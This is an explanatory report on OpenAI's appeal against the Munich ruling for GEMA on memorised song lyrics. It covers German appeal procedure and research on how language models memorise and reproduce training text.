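# OpenAI's appeal against the German ruling for GEMA on song lyrics

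## The dispute between GEMA and OpenAI

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine German songs because its language models contained them and ChatGPT displayed them on request. *OpenAI challenges AI copyright ruling in Germany that backed rightsholders* (Hersey and Westphal, 2025) reported a month later that OpenAI had appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. OpenAI disputes the court's understanding of the technology, arguing that a model stores no texts, only statistical patterns learned from the whole of its training data.

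The full German judgment is public as LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), roughly "unlawful reproduction through memorisation of works in and by an AI language model". LG München I is the German abbreviation for the Regional Court, and lawyers also use it to refer to the judgment.

### The parties, the songs and the models

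The claimant, GEMA, is Germany's collecting society for music. A songwriter cannot negotiate with every radio station, streaming service and concert hall, so composers, lyricists and music publishers hand their rights to GEMA, which sells licences, collects the fees and pays its members. GEMA (2024) put its membership at around 95,000 when it announced the lawsuit, and it also represents more than two million rightholders worldwide.

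GEMA's members have been able to give it the rights in written lyrics for only the past several years, according to its *Fragen und Antworten zu den KI-Klagen gegen Suno AI und Open AI* (2025), a set of questions and answers on its AI lawsuits. GEMA's subsidiaries license those rights to streaming services that show the words while a song plays. For this lawsuit, GEMA signed extra agreements with the lyricists and publishers at the end of 2024, which gave it the exclusive right to use the lyrics in AI systems, from training to output. OpenAI argued that the contracts were unclear and that GEMA had not shown an unbroken chain of rights. The Regional Court found the contracts sufficient (paragraphs 140 to 153).

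GEMA says that it wants payment for its members' works and does not want to keep them out of AI systems. In September 2024 it presented a licensing model for this use. OpenAI argued in its defence that GEMA had abused the right to sue by picking a handful of lyrics to force an improper licensing scheme on the company. The court rejected this argument, writing that a collecting society has an interest both in selling licences and in stopping people who use the works without one (LG München I, paragraph 224).

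GEMA sued two OpenAI companies. The court left their names out of the published judgment, but *GEMA v. OpenAI*, an entry in the law firm Hogan Lovells' case tracker, identifies them as OpenAI Ireland Ltd and OpenAI LLC. OpenAI LLC, the American company, offered ChatGPT to European users from its launch on 30 November 2022. OpenAI Ireland took over the service for the European Economic Area on 14 December 2023, while OpenAI LLC continued to offer the mobile app. Some of the servers that hold the models are in Germany.

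The nine lyrics are familiar to most Germans:

- "Atemlos", by Kristina Bach
- "36 Grad", by Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate and Ulf Leo Sommer
- "Bochum" and "Männer", by Herbert Grönemeyer
- "Über den Wolken", by Reinhard Mey
- "Junge", by Jan Vetter
- "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist", by Rolf Zuckowski

The last two are a Christmas song and a birthday song. Popularity matters technically as well as commercially, because a text that appears on many websites is likely to appear many times in the training data. Researchers suspect that this repetition is a main cause of memorisation.

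GEMA's claims concern GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the judges call models 4 and 4o. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany on 30 April 2025 and presented its successor, GPT-5, that August, both before the ruling. Klos (2025), who covered the case for the trade publication JUVE Patent, reports that the parties disagreed at the hearing about whether newer versions also infringe.

### From the first letter to the judgment

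The dispute began with a reservation of rights, a declaration by which a rightholder opts out of automated analysis of its works. In May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released, GEMA's members voted to let the society make such declarations for them. On 19 December 2023, GEMA wrote to the OpenAI group's parent company, which it did not later sue, and pointed to the reservation on its website.

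On 6 November 2024, GEMA's lawyers sent the two defendants a formal warning. In German practice, such a letter gives the recipient the chance to promise in writing to stop, with a penalty for breaking the promise. OpenAI did not make this promise, and GEMA filed suit on 13 November. OpenAI said publicly that it respected creators' rights and was in productive talks with many of them, as The Decoder's *German music rights group GEMA sues OpenAI over unlicensed song lyrics* (2024) reported. It also pointed out that rightholders could already opt out of training.

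Both sides agreed in court that the nine lyrics were in the data on which OpenAI had trained its models. Paragraph 12 of LG München I lists this among the facts of the case, and the judges later call it undisputed. The OpenAI companies denied that the lyrics were still in the models after training. They also denied that they, rather than their users, were responsible when ChatGPT displayed the lyrics.

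The court's 42nd Civil Chamber, which specialises in copyright, heard the case on 29 September 2025. Elke Schwager, the presiding judge, spent more than an hour introducing it, and Klos reports that the chamber's sympathy for GEMA's main points was already apparent. In *Europe's first AI policy lawsuit*, a statement GEMA issued the same day, its general counsel Kai Welp said the hearing had shown that copyright law applies to the various processes in AI systems.

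Much of the law involved is European, so the Munich court could have asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret it. Klos writes that both parties wanted this, but the judges mention only a request from GEMA. They refused it and gave judgment on 11 November. OpenAI said it disagreed and stressed, in a statement carried by CTV News' *German court rules against OpenAI in copyright case*, that the decision covered "a limited set of lyrics".

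### What copyright in a lyric covers

A song's lyrics have a separate copyright from its tune. The law protects a text if it is its author's own intellectual creation. For written works, the Court of Justice has held that this creation lies in the choice, order and combination of words, since nobody owns single words. The Regional Court had no doubt that all nine lyrics qualify. It also held that short parts can qualify on their own, including the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" and four lines of "Männer" totalling 15 words.

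Copyright does not protect information about a text, so anyone may work out which words a lyricist favours, how the sentences are structured or how often a phrase recurs, and use the findings. The case depends on whether OpenAI's models contain information of this kind, as OpenAI says, or the lyrics themselves, as GEMA says.

GEMA relied on more than one of the rights that copyright gives an owner. The reproduction right is the exclusive right to copy a work, in whole or in part, by any process. The right of making available to the public covers offering a work so that people can access it when and where they choose, as on a website. Both rights extend to altered versions if the original's creative features remain recognisable, which matters because ChatGPT often got the lyrics partly wrong. Authors also have moral rights, which protect their personal connection to the work by letting them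 insist on being named correctly and object to distortion.

These rules exist in both EU and German law. An EU directive sets the result that national law must achieve, and each member state writes the rules into its own statutes. National judges apply the national text but must read it in line with the directive, as the Court of Justice interprets it. The reproduction right is in Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive and section 16 of the German Copyright Act. The right of making available to the public is in Article 3 of the directive and section 19a of the Act.

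OpenAI relied mainly on the exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which Germany implemented in section 44b of its Copyright Act. It permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns, trends and correlations. The exception does not apply if the rightsholder has validly reserved their rights.

### The vocabulary of language models

A user types a question or instruction (the prompt), and ChatGPT displays an answer (the output). The language model behind ChatGPT works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one an index number. The same token always gets the same number.

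The model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that determine how strongly a signal passes from one part of the network to the next. Training adjusts these numbers. When a prompt arrives, the model uses them to compute a probability for each token that might come next, and a further step, called decoding, picks one. The system adds that token to the text and runs the whole sequence through the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

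The system output the words of "Atemlos" without opening a file that contained them at any point in this process. Researchers call it regurgitation when a training text appears in the output, and memorisation when a model has retained a text in a form from which it can generate the text again. The parties disagreed about what memorisation means. OpenAI argued that it is only another name for the observed behaviour and therefore reveals nothing about what is inside the model (paragraph 82 of LG München I). The judges took it to describe the model's contents, and at paragraph 169 they define it as the complete incorporation of training data into the parameters.

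### Three phases, and what GEMA attacked

The judges divided a model's life into three phases (paragraph 166). In the first, the developer collects texts and converts them into a machine-readable format. The second is training. In the third, users enter prompts and the finished model generates outputs.

The scheme comes from a 2016 law article and a 2024 ruling of the Hamburg Regional Court on an image data set, and it is slightly dated. The Regional Court describes the second phase as analysing the data and enriching them with "meta-information". That description fits the labelling of a data set better than the training of a language model, which changes the model's parameters but not the data. The phrase does not seem to affect the result, but a company with OpenAI's complaint will notice it.

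GEMA challenged two sets of copies. The first set, from the second phase, is in the models, where the court found that training had fixed the lyrics in the parameters. The second set is made in the third phase, when ChatGPT shows a lyric on a user's screen and saves it in the chat history on OpenAI's servers. GEMA also alleged that OpenAI was making the lyrics available to the public through these outputs.

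The case did not cover the first phase, in which OpenAI must have copied the lyrics to assemble its training data. The judges remarked that the exception for text and data mining can in principle cover such copies, but stated in paragraph 200 that they were not in dispute. In lecture slides that give the court's answer for each phase, the law professor Förster (2026) lists the first phase as permitted. That is a fair reading of the court's view, but the remark is not binding because nobody had challenged those copies.

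Many accounts of the ruling do not make these distinctions. Klos began his report by saying that OpenAI needs a GEMA licence if it wants to train ChatGPT on German musicians' lyrics. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* says that the court held unlicensed training on lyrics unlawful. GEMA wrote in its annual report that OpenAI had broken the law through "the training and operation of ChatGPT". CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* is more careful and contrasts the Hamburg case, which concerned the making of a data set, with the Munich case, which concerned storage in the model and reproduction in the output.

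The orders forbid OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics of nine songs in its models or displaying them, but do not forbid training on lyrics. OpenAI would not breach the orders by training a model on "Bochum", for example, if the model did not retain the lyrics.

Still, the looser version, that the ruling forbids training without a licence, has some basis. The forbidden copy is made during training, so a developer cannot avoid it by changing the chat window alone. At paragraph 209 the judges also go further than they needed to, writing that if the state of the art offers no way to prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works. OpenAI had told them that it could not completely prevent its models from generating training texts. Together, these two statements leave rather little practical difference between a ban on memorised copies and a ban on unlicensed training,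 even though the court ordered only the first.

### The result

GEMA won on nearly everything. The court rejected its claim that OpenAI had violated the lyricists' general right of personality, which protects a person's identity and reputation under German law, by crediting them with garbled texts. For "36 Grad" and "Junge", this claim failed on the facts because ChatGPT had credited the bands that perform the songs, not the lyricists. For the other songs, the judges reasoned that the right protects people from being credited with someone else's work, whereas these outputs were altered versions of the lyricists' own songs. They also saw no serious harm to the lyricists' standing. They did not decide whether the garbling distorted the songs in breach of moral rights, because the outputs were already unlawful on other grounds.

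| GEMA's claim | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI must stop copying the lyrics in its models | Succeeded |
| OpenAI must stop copying the lyrics in ChatGPT's outputs | Succeeded |
| OpenAI must stop making the lyrics available to the public through those outputs | Succeeded |
| OpenAI must stop naming the lyricists as authors of altered texts | Dismissed |
| OpenAI must disclose the extent of its use and the revenue from it | Succeeded for the copyright infringements |
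| OpenAI owes damages | Succeeded for the copyright infringements; amount still open |
| GEMA may publish the ruling in a newspaper at OpenAI's expense | Succeeded, once the ruling is final |
| OpenAI must pay GEMA's legal costs for the formal warning | Succeeded in large part |

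## The appeal and what the higher court can do

OpenAI did not need permission to appeal, because the losing side in a German civil case may take a Regional Court's judgment to the Higher Regional Court if more than a small sum is at stake. Here, the judges valued GEMA's successful claims at €480,000 when calculating the lawyers' fees for GEMA's formal warning.

### When OpenAI appealed

Hersey and Westphal reported the appeal for MLex, a regulatory news service, on 10 December 2025. The published copy of the LG München I ruling lists the appeal as 6 U 3662/25 e. The 6 stands for the Higher Regional Court's 6th Civil Senate, the U for civil appeals, and the 25 for 2025, the year the case reached the court.

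The date also fits the deadline. Section 517 of the German Code of Civil Procedure gives the losing side one month to appeal from the day it receives the full written judgment. If OpenAI's lawyers received it on the day of the ruling, they had until 11 December.

OpenAI cannot have filed the appeal itself in April 2026, as some accounts suggest. They may mean the written grounds, which a party can file separately. These are due two months after the party receives the judgment, so in mid-January 2026 if OpenAI received it on the day of the ruling. The presiding judge can extend the deadline by up to a month without the opponent's consent, and by longer with it. If GEMA consented, OpenAI could have filed its grounds in April, but this is only a guess. There is no public record of what happened in the case that month.

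### What the two sides have said about it

On the day of the ruling, OpenAI played down its scope by stressing how few lyrics it covered. A month later, *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'* (Preiss and Hersey, 2025) reported that OpenAI's early indications of its grounds stressed the ruling's significant impact on Germany and the EU as well as on the company. The two positions are compatible because the orders cover nine songs, while the reasoning would apply to any text that a model has memorised.

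Preiss and Hersey expected the appeal to depend on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. Under section 513 of the Code, OpenAI must show either an error of law or facts that justify a different result. Economic impact is not in itself a ground of appeal, but it could support OpenAI's argument that a ban would be disproportionate. OpenAI told the Regional Court that it might have to withdraw ChatGPT from Germany, but this did not persuade the judges.

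The best-known summary of OpenAI's position is that the ruling misunderstands how AI models work. It is unclear where that wording first appeared, and it may be a paraphrase, but OpenAI had already made the same point in substance in its defence. It told the judges, for example, that the probabilities linking one token to the next do not exist in a model and arise only when it processes a prompt (paragraph 78).

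OpenAI's written grounds of appeal are not public, since German courts do not normally publish the parties' briefs. The Regional Court also issued two secrecy orders during the case, on 25 June and 26 September 2025, and GEMA asked it to lift the secrecy. The judges' summary of OpenAI's defence, in paragraphs 75 to 118 of the ruling, is therefore the fullest public guide to what the company may argue on appeal.

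In its annual report, GEMA calls the ruling a milestone for all creators, but no GEMA statement about the appeal has surfaced. No public source shows that GEMA appealed against the part it lost, the claim about the lyricists' right of personality. The judges' figures imply that this claim was worth about €120,000, a fifth of the total.

GEMA may not have had to decide immediately whether to appeal. A party that misses the deadline for its own appeal can still join the opponent's appeal, normally until its reply to the grounds of appeal is due. This cross-appeal lapses if the opponent withdraws the main appeal. Without an appeal or cross-appeal from GEMA, the Higher Regional Court cannot make OpenAI's position worse than the first ruling left it.

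### How far the first court's findings bind the appeal judges

A German appeal is mainly a check for errors. Appeal courts heard the facts afresh until a reform in 2002, but they must now start from the facts the first court found. Section 529 of the Code of Civil Procedure makes an exception where there are specific reasons to doubt that a finding is correct or complete.

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, requires only some likelihood, which can be below 50%, that fresh evidence would overturn the finding. If such doubts exist, the appeal judges must establish the fact themselves, and they can appoint an expert to help.

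Doubts can arise if the first judges ignored an offer of evidence or answered a technical question without the necessary knowledge. OpenAI has a basis for the second complaint. The judgment mentions no court-appointed expert, and the judges took the science of memorisation from research papers that GEMA had filed as exhibits. Under German case law, judges who decide a specialist question without an expert are expected to explain the source of their own expertise and to warn the parties beforehand. The first judges gave no such explanation in paragraphs 168 to 175 of the judgment, although they may have given the warning at the hearing.

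GEMA can fairly answer that the finding rests mostly on a comparison anyone can make. The lyrics were in the training data, simple questions brought them out again, and texts of that length and complexity do not recur by chance. The finding is more vulnerable where the judges say that the models took over the lyrics "completely" (paragraph 203), because for "36 Grad" ChatGPT produced the exact chorus and then an invented verse. GEMA blamed such errors on decoding. OpenAI denied that its technology has a separate decoding algorithm that runs after the model (paragraph 77), and the judges did not resolve the point.

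An expert with access to GPT-4 and GPT-4o could test for memorisation by measuring how probable the models make each successive word of a lyric. The judges describe this kind of test in paragraph 171. OpenAI would take a risk by asking for one, because the results could help either side.

New facts face a stricter test. Under section 531, a party may introduce them on appeal only in limited circumstances:

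- The first court overlooked the point or considered it irrelevant.
- A procedural error by the first court kept the party from raising them.
- The party was not careless in leaving them out.

The appeal court also accepts new facts that the other side does not dispute. Even so, the restriction on new facts could hurt OpenAI, which left gaps in its first defence. For instance, to use the separate exception for research organisations, a commercial body must either reinvest all its profits in research or work in the public interest under a state-recognised mandate. The judges noted that the OpenAI companies had not claimed to meet these conditions (paragraph 213). When they found the companies negligent, they also noted that neither claimed to have taken legal advice (paragraph 233).

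Nor can OpenAI easily take back facts that it left undisputed, above all that the nine lyrics were in the training data.

### Which objections are about fact and which about law

The appeal judges are much freer on questions of law, which they decide for themselves. They can correct errors in how the lower court applied copyright law, even if OpenAI has not raised them. The table sorts OpenAI's main objections accordingly.

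| OpenAI's objection | Fact or law? | What the Regional Court did |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs do not prove that the lyrics are in the models | Fact | Found that the lyrics are in the models (paragraphs 168 to 175) |
| GEMA provoked the outputs | Fact | Disagreed, because the prompts were very simple (173 and 174) |
| There is no copy without an identifiable set of data that embodies the lyric | Law | Held that copyright law does not require one (184 and 185) |
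| The text and data mining exception covers copies that training leaves in a model | Law | Held that it does not (201 to 211) |
| Rightholders consented by putting the lyrics online | Both | Left open whether they had put them online, and held that this would not amount to consent to training (218 and 219) |
| The user, not OpenAI, makes the copies in ChatGPT's answers | Law, applied to the facts about the prompts | Held OpenAI responsible (275 to 279) |
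| A ban would be disproportionate | Both | Found no special hardship (225 to 229) |

OpenAI's complaint that the court misunderstood the technology is only partly a dispute about fact. At paragraph 186, the judges expressly left open how memorisation works. They thought it irrelevant whether one says that a model stores texts or, as OpenAI prefers, reflects patterns learned from all its training data. It was enough for them that the model contains the lyrics in a form from which it can reproduce them.

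OpenAI could therefore convince the appeal judges of much of its technical account and still lose. To avoid that, it could show that the outputs are not good evidence of what is in the model, which means challenging a finding of fact, or that the law requires more than the ability to reproduce a text. The legal argument looks more promising, since the appeal judges owe the lower court no deference on law. If they accepted it, the internal workings of the models would become relevant, and the judges would probably need an expert.

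The exception for text and data mining could have a similar effect. The Regional Court held that the exception did not cover copies in the model, so it never decided whether GEMA had validly reserved its members' rights. If the appeal judges read the exception more broadly, they would have to decide this. They would need to know when OpenAI copied the lyrics, from which websites, and whether those sites had barred automated collection. The parties disagree about much of this, and both could bring new facts because the first court treated the question as irrelevant.

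### The possible outcomes

The Higher Regional Court can reject an appeal without a hearing if its judges agree unanimously that the appeal has no prospect of success and the case has no fundamental importance. Such a rejection seems unlikely here, because the Regional Court acknowledged that the highest courts had not yet settled the scope of the reproduction right and the text and data mining exceptions, and that no view clearly prevailed among lawyers (paragraph 233).

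After a hearing, the judges could uphold the ruling, overturn it or change part of it. A split result is quite possible, because the Regional Court issued separate orders for the copies in the models and for the outputs. OpenAI could get the first order overturned and remain subject to the second. The Regional Court held at paragraph 262 that making a lyric available to the public does not depend on a fixed copy that users can call up, so that part of its reasoning could still apply even if the higher court found that the models contain no copies.

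GEMA also asked the court to find, if the claim about making the lyrics available failed, that the outputs communicated them to the public in some other way. The Regional Court did not need to decide this fallback claim. OpenAI's appeal automatically brings it before the Higher Regional Court, so GEMA does not need to cross-appeal to preserve it.

The appeal judges should normally take any missing evidence and decide the case themselves. They may send it back to the Regional Court for a serious procedural error, but only if a party asks and the error makes extensive or costly evidence-taking necessary.

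The two sides could also end the dispute themselves. OpenAI could withdraw its appeal, which would leave the first ruling in place. Or the parties could settle, perhaps with a licence, and the Higher Regional Court would then not rule on whether memorisation is copying.

### The Federal Court of Justice

The losing side in the Higher Regional Court can appeal to the Federal Court of Justice only with permission. The Higher Regional Court grants permission if the case is of fundamental importance or if a decision would develop the law or keep it uniform. If it refuses, the losing side can ask the Federal Court of Justice for permission.

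A further appeal, to the Federal Court of Justice in Karlsruhe, deals only with law. The judges there accept the facts as the Higher Regional Court in Munich found them, unless that court made a procedural error in finding them, and they do not hear their own expert. OpenAI's best chance to change the technical findings is therefore in Munich. If the Federal Court of Justice thought the law required further facts, it would send the case back.

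### Why the Regional Court did not ask the Court of Justice

The case could also go to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. GEMA asked for a reference to that court in a written submission on 12 June 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, OpenAI suggested one too, although the judges record only GEMA's request.

GEMA had a tactical reason. A Hungarian court had already referred a dispute over Google's chatbot, Like Company v Google, to the Court of Justice of the EU, and GEMA complained that the Hungarian court's questions described the technology imprecisely. That could lead to an answer that did not fit the Munich case.

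The judges declined to refer questions to the Court of Justice (paragraphs 309 to 312), which they were free to do because theirs was a court of first instance. They had no doubts about the reproduction right or the right of making available to the public, because the Court of Justice had interpreted both many times. They thought the text and data mining exception so clearly did not apply that they had no need to ask about it. They were also confident that the Court of Justice would understand the central problem in the Hungarian case despite any weaknesses in the questions referred.

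The refusal is lawful but not wholly convincing. The judges wrote at paragraph 233 that the scope of the reproduction right and of the exceptions was unsettled. A court may be confident in its answer to a disputed question, but it is harder to see why the judges relied on the Hungarian case if nothing needed clarifying. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, understood the judges to mean that the Court of Justice would clarify these questions in that case.

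The Higher Regional Court will also be free to decide whether to refer questions to the Court of Justice, as long as the losing side can still seek a further appeal. The Federal Court of Justice, as the court of last resort, must refer any question of EU law on which its decision depends, unless the Court of Justice has already answered it or the answer leaves no reasonable doubt. Because lawyers disagree so much about language models, a decision not to refer would be hard to justify unless the Hungarian case settles the point.

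A reference to the Court of Justice would pause the German case, probably for more than a year. The Court of Justice could say what counts as a reproduction and which copies the text and data mining exception permits. It would not decide whether GPT-4 contains "Atemlos", because the German courts find the facts and apply the law to them.

### Where the case stands

The appeal is still pending, as far as the public record shows. An undated Hogan Lovells page lists it as pending. The latest dated confirmation is from 31 July 2026, when the music magazine laut.de mentioned in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that the OpenAI ruling was still under appeal. No hearing date, stay or decision had become public by early December 2026. The ruling is not final, but GEMA can enforce the main orders in the meantime if it provides security.

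The only public estimate of the timetable comes from OpenAI, which told the Regional Court to expect about 18 months before an appeal hearing. Counted from the ruling, that would put the hearing in roughly May 2027 and the decision some time later. OpenAI had a reason to estimate high, because it was asking the court to make GEMA provide more security for the profits OpenAI might lose during the wait. Still, no hearing has been reported after almost 13 months, which suggests that the estimate was not far off.

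## How a language model comes to repeat a text from its training

If the Higher Regional Court has to examine the inner workings of the models, it will need to know how training changes their parameters, why ChatGPT's answers vary, and how to tell a retained text from a good guess.

### Learning to predict the next token

Pre-training, the first stage of training, repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The software gives the model a passage from the training data, and at each position the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, using only the tokens before it. The correct answer is the token that actually comes next in the passage.

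The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. At a probability of 20% the loss is about 1.6, and at 99% it is 0.01. The software then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the loss, moves every parameter a tiny step in the better direction, and goes on to the next batch of text.

The losses over a passage add up to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole passage. Reducing the loss therefore means making the model more likely to generate that exact passage. This is true of a weather report and of "Atemlos" alike, so the training process does not distinguish between learning German and learning a particular song.

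Repetition in the training data leads a language model to repeat a text. All texts share the same parameters, so the adjustments made for a recipe and for a football report partly cancel out. What remains is mostly what many texts have in common, such as grammar, stock phrases and well-known facts. A lyric on a single web page usually has little lasting effect of its own. The same lyric on hundreds of lyrics sites, fan pages and chord sheets pushes the parameters in the same direction hundreds of times, until the model gives nearly all the probability to the lyric's next word. The LG München I judgment contains a similar explanation among the facts of the case (paragraph 24), namely that an output may match a training text because that sequence of tokens appeared in training in an especially stable or frequent form.

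Developers later train the model on selected prompts with ideal answers, and human reviewers rate its outputs for qualities such as clarity and politeness (paragraph 16). This turns a program that continues texts into one that answers questions.

### From probabilities to words

When a prompt arrives, the model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, which can be any number. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If z is a token's score and T is a setting called temperature, the probability of token i is:

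pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A low temperature increases the differences between the scores, and a high one reduces them. For an example with only three possible tokens, the table gives the probability of the highest-scoring token, first when the scores are fairly close and then when one is much higher than the others.

| Temperature | Scores of 5, 3 and 1 | Scores of 10, 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | over 99.99% |
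| 1 | 86.7% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 96.0% |

At temperature 0, the system always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Otherwise it samples, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Many systems first discard the unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps only the k most probable tokens. The random numbers come from a generator with a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same series (paragraph 21).

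Randomness in choosing the next token has a large effect where several tokens are plausible, and hardly any where one has nearly all the probability. GEMA relied on this when it told the court that ChatGPT's introductions and closing remarks vary from one answer to the next, while the lyrics in between stay much the same (paragraph 43).

### The chance of a whole chorus

The probability of generating a text word for word is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the prompt and all the tokens before it. For a chorus of 50 tokens:

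P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If each token has a probability of 0.99, the model has about a 60% chance of reproducing the chorus exactly. At 0.9 the chance is about 0.5%, and at 0.5 it is about one in 10¹⁵. In real texts the probability varies from token to token, but the calculation shows how quickly small uncertainties compound.

A probability of 0.5 at each step is like choosing between two equally good words every time. That makes about 10¹⁵ plausible choruses, and the real one is no more likely than any of the others. A model that generates the real one in six tries out of ten must have memorised information about that particular chorus, because no knowledge of German or of pop songs would single it out.

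A short match may only reflect good prediction, since ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a 35% chance of appearing together. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from those data. For comparison, they did the same with 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. Under greedy decoding, the model got the next 10 tokens exactly right for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the new ones, which it could not have memorised, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability.

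With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The second figure came from a single passage that turned out to overlap with the training data. An exact match of that length is therefore strong evidence that the model was trained on the text.

This matters for the shortest texts in the Munich case, such as the four protected lines of "Männer". Those 15 words probably fall between the two tested lengths when counted in tokens, so an exact match of those lines alone would be weaker evidence than a match of a whole verse.

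### Where the randomness comes from

GEMA told the Regional Court that a trained model is a fixed mathematical function (paragraph 36). Its parameters do not change when people use it, and the same input always yields the same probabilities. Outputs vary only because of decoding, the later step that selects words using those probabilities. GEMA called this variation a design choice that OpenAI could switch off. If that is right, the lyrics are a stable part of the model, and chance affects only their appearance in the output.

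OpenAI disagreed with nearly all of this. It argued that the model learns patterns from the whole dataset, that probabilities arise only with a prompt, and that there is no separate decoding stage (76 to 78). It also argued that the parameters keep changing after training (83).

The research supports GEMA on the fixed function. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which the model's weights turn a sequence of tokens into scores and a separate decoding scheme uses the scores to choose words. The facts in the judgment also support GEMA. Customers who use OpenAI's programming interface can set the temperature (19) and request the probabilities before temperature and sampling are applied (23). OpenAI may mean only that its software carries out both steps together,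 but that would not change the mathematics.

OpenAI is right that developers keep adjusting the parameters after pre-training, but each adjustment produces a new version of the model, whose parameters are fixed while it answers prompts. GEMA's account also oversimplifies slightly, because rounding on real hardware can differ between runs and occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, even at temperature 0.

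OpenAI also said that the models behind ChatGPT do not always pick the most probable token, because doing so can trap a model in repetition loops (79). That is a good reason to want some randomness. By this account, the randomness comes from how tokens are picked, as GEMA said.

The claim that probabilities arise only with a prompt is literally true, but the parameters and the prompt together determine how probable the words of "Bochum" are. Similarly, a formula for compound interest contains no table of future balances, yet the formula and the deposit together determine the balance in ten years. Researchers can calculate the probability of the words by running the prompt and the text through the model once, without randomly choosing any tokens.

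OpenAI's point does imply that a text has no single probability. A lyric may be nearly certain after one question and very unlikely after another. The length of the prompt matters too. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*. Prompts of 50 tokens from the book could extract about 12.5% of it in short pieces. With the same model parameters, prompts of 800 tokens could extract nearly 80%.

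Parameters generally contain patterns learned from the whole dataset, but this does not exclude memorisation. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, agree with OpenAI that the weights hold statistical relationships and not files. They describe memorisation as the case in which those relationships are strong enough for the model to generate a work from its training data. Lemley has represented AI companies in American copyright cases, so this description is unlikely to be slanted towards rightholders. In an earlier article, which the Munich judges cite, Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue that extractable text must be in the parameters because "[t]here is nowhere else it could be."

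GEMA went too far when it blamed every mistake in the outputs on the randomness of decoding (42). Cooper and colleagues give a counterexample. They prompted Llama 1 13B, an older Meta model, with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and used greedy decoding, which involves no randomness. The model continued with a slightly altered version of the text. Under sampling, the exact wording had a 14.3% chance of appearing, and the chance of getting either that wording or one of two close variants was about 35.8%. Mistakes in a memorised text can therefore come from the model's own probabilities. The judgment contains no token probabilities for the nine lyrics, so the source of ChatGPT's mistakes is unknown.

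The same study shows that a text can be slightly wrong and still come from memorisation. This weakens OpenAI's argument that nearly all the altered lyrics were hallucinations, meaning invented content, and therefore not regurgitation (89). The researchers could extract 1.42% of Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B when they required the exact wording and 2.57% when they allowed small differences. For some passages, the exact wording had no chance of appearing, while near-copies had a combined chance of over 85%.

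### What researchers have extracted

Researchers knew that language models could repeat text from their training before ChatGPT existed. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) recovered verbatim passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, which the judges cite at paragraph 169. Much of the later work reported averages across a training set, which are of limited use in a copyright case about particular works.

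In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They chose most of the books at random or because their authors were suing Meta, and added some popular and some obscure titles. They cut each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, starting a new one every 10 characters. They used the first 50 tokens of each window as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to an average of about 87% per token.

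Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but there were striking exceptions. The table shows how much of two books lies in passages that a model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing exactly. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
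| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models were trained on a collection that contains both books. For Llama 3.1 70B, 43% of *Harry Potter* lies in passages that the model has at least a 50% chance of reproducing exactly. The researchers gave this model only the first few words of the first chapter and let it continue from its own output, using a decoding method without randomness. With one small fix at the chapter breaks, it generated the whole 304-page book almost word for word.

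A low average rate of memorisation can hide individual texts that a model has memorised almost entirely. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages in a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but these included almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. In Munich, GEMA said that memorisation affects at least 1% of training data, and that OpenAI calls it a "rare bug" (69 and 70). Both descriptions can be accurate, but they provide little evidence about whether a model memorised a particular song, such as "Über den Wolken".

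To check that they were not counting lucky guesses, the researchers ran the same test on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold for extraction. In one of these books, even with long prompts, the most likely of some 62,000 passages had a chance of about one in 10 quadrillion of being reproduced. That is similar to the chance in the example of a chorus with 0.5 per token, and about 10 trillion times lower than the threshold.

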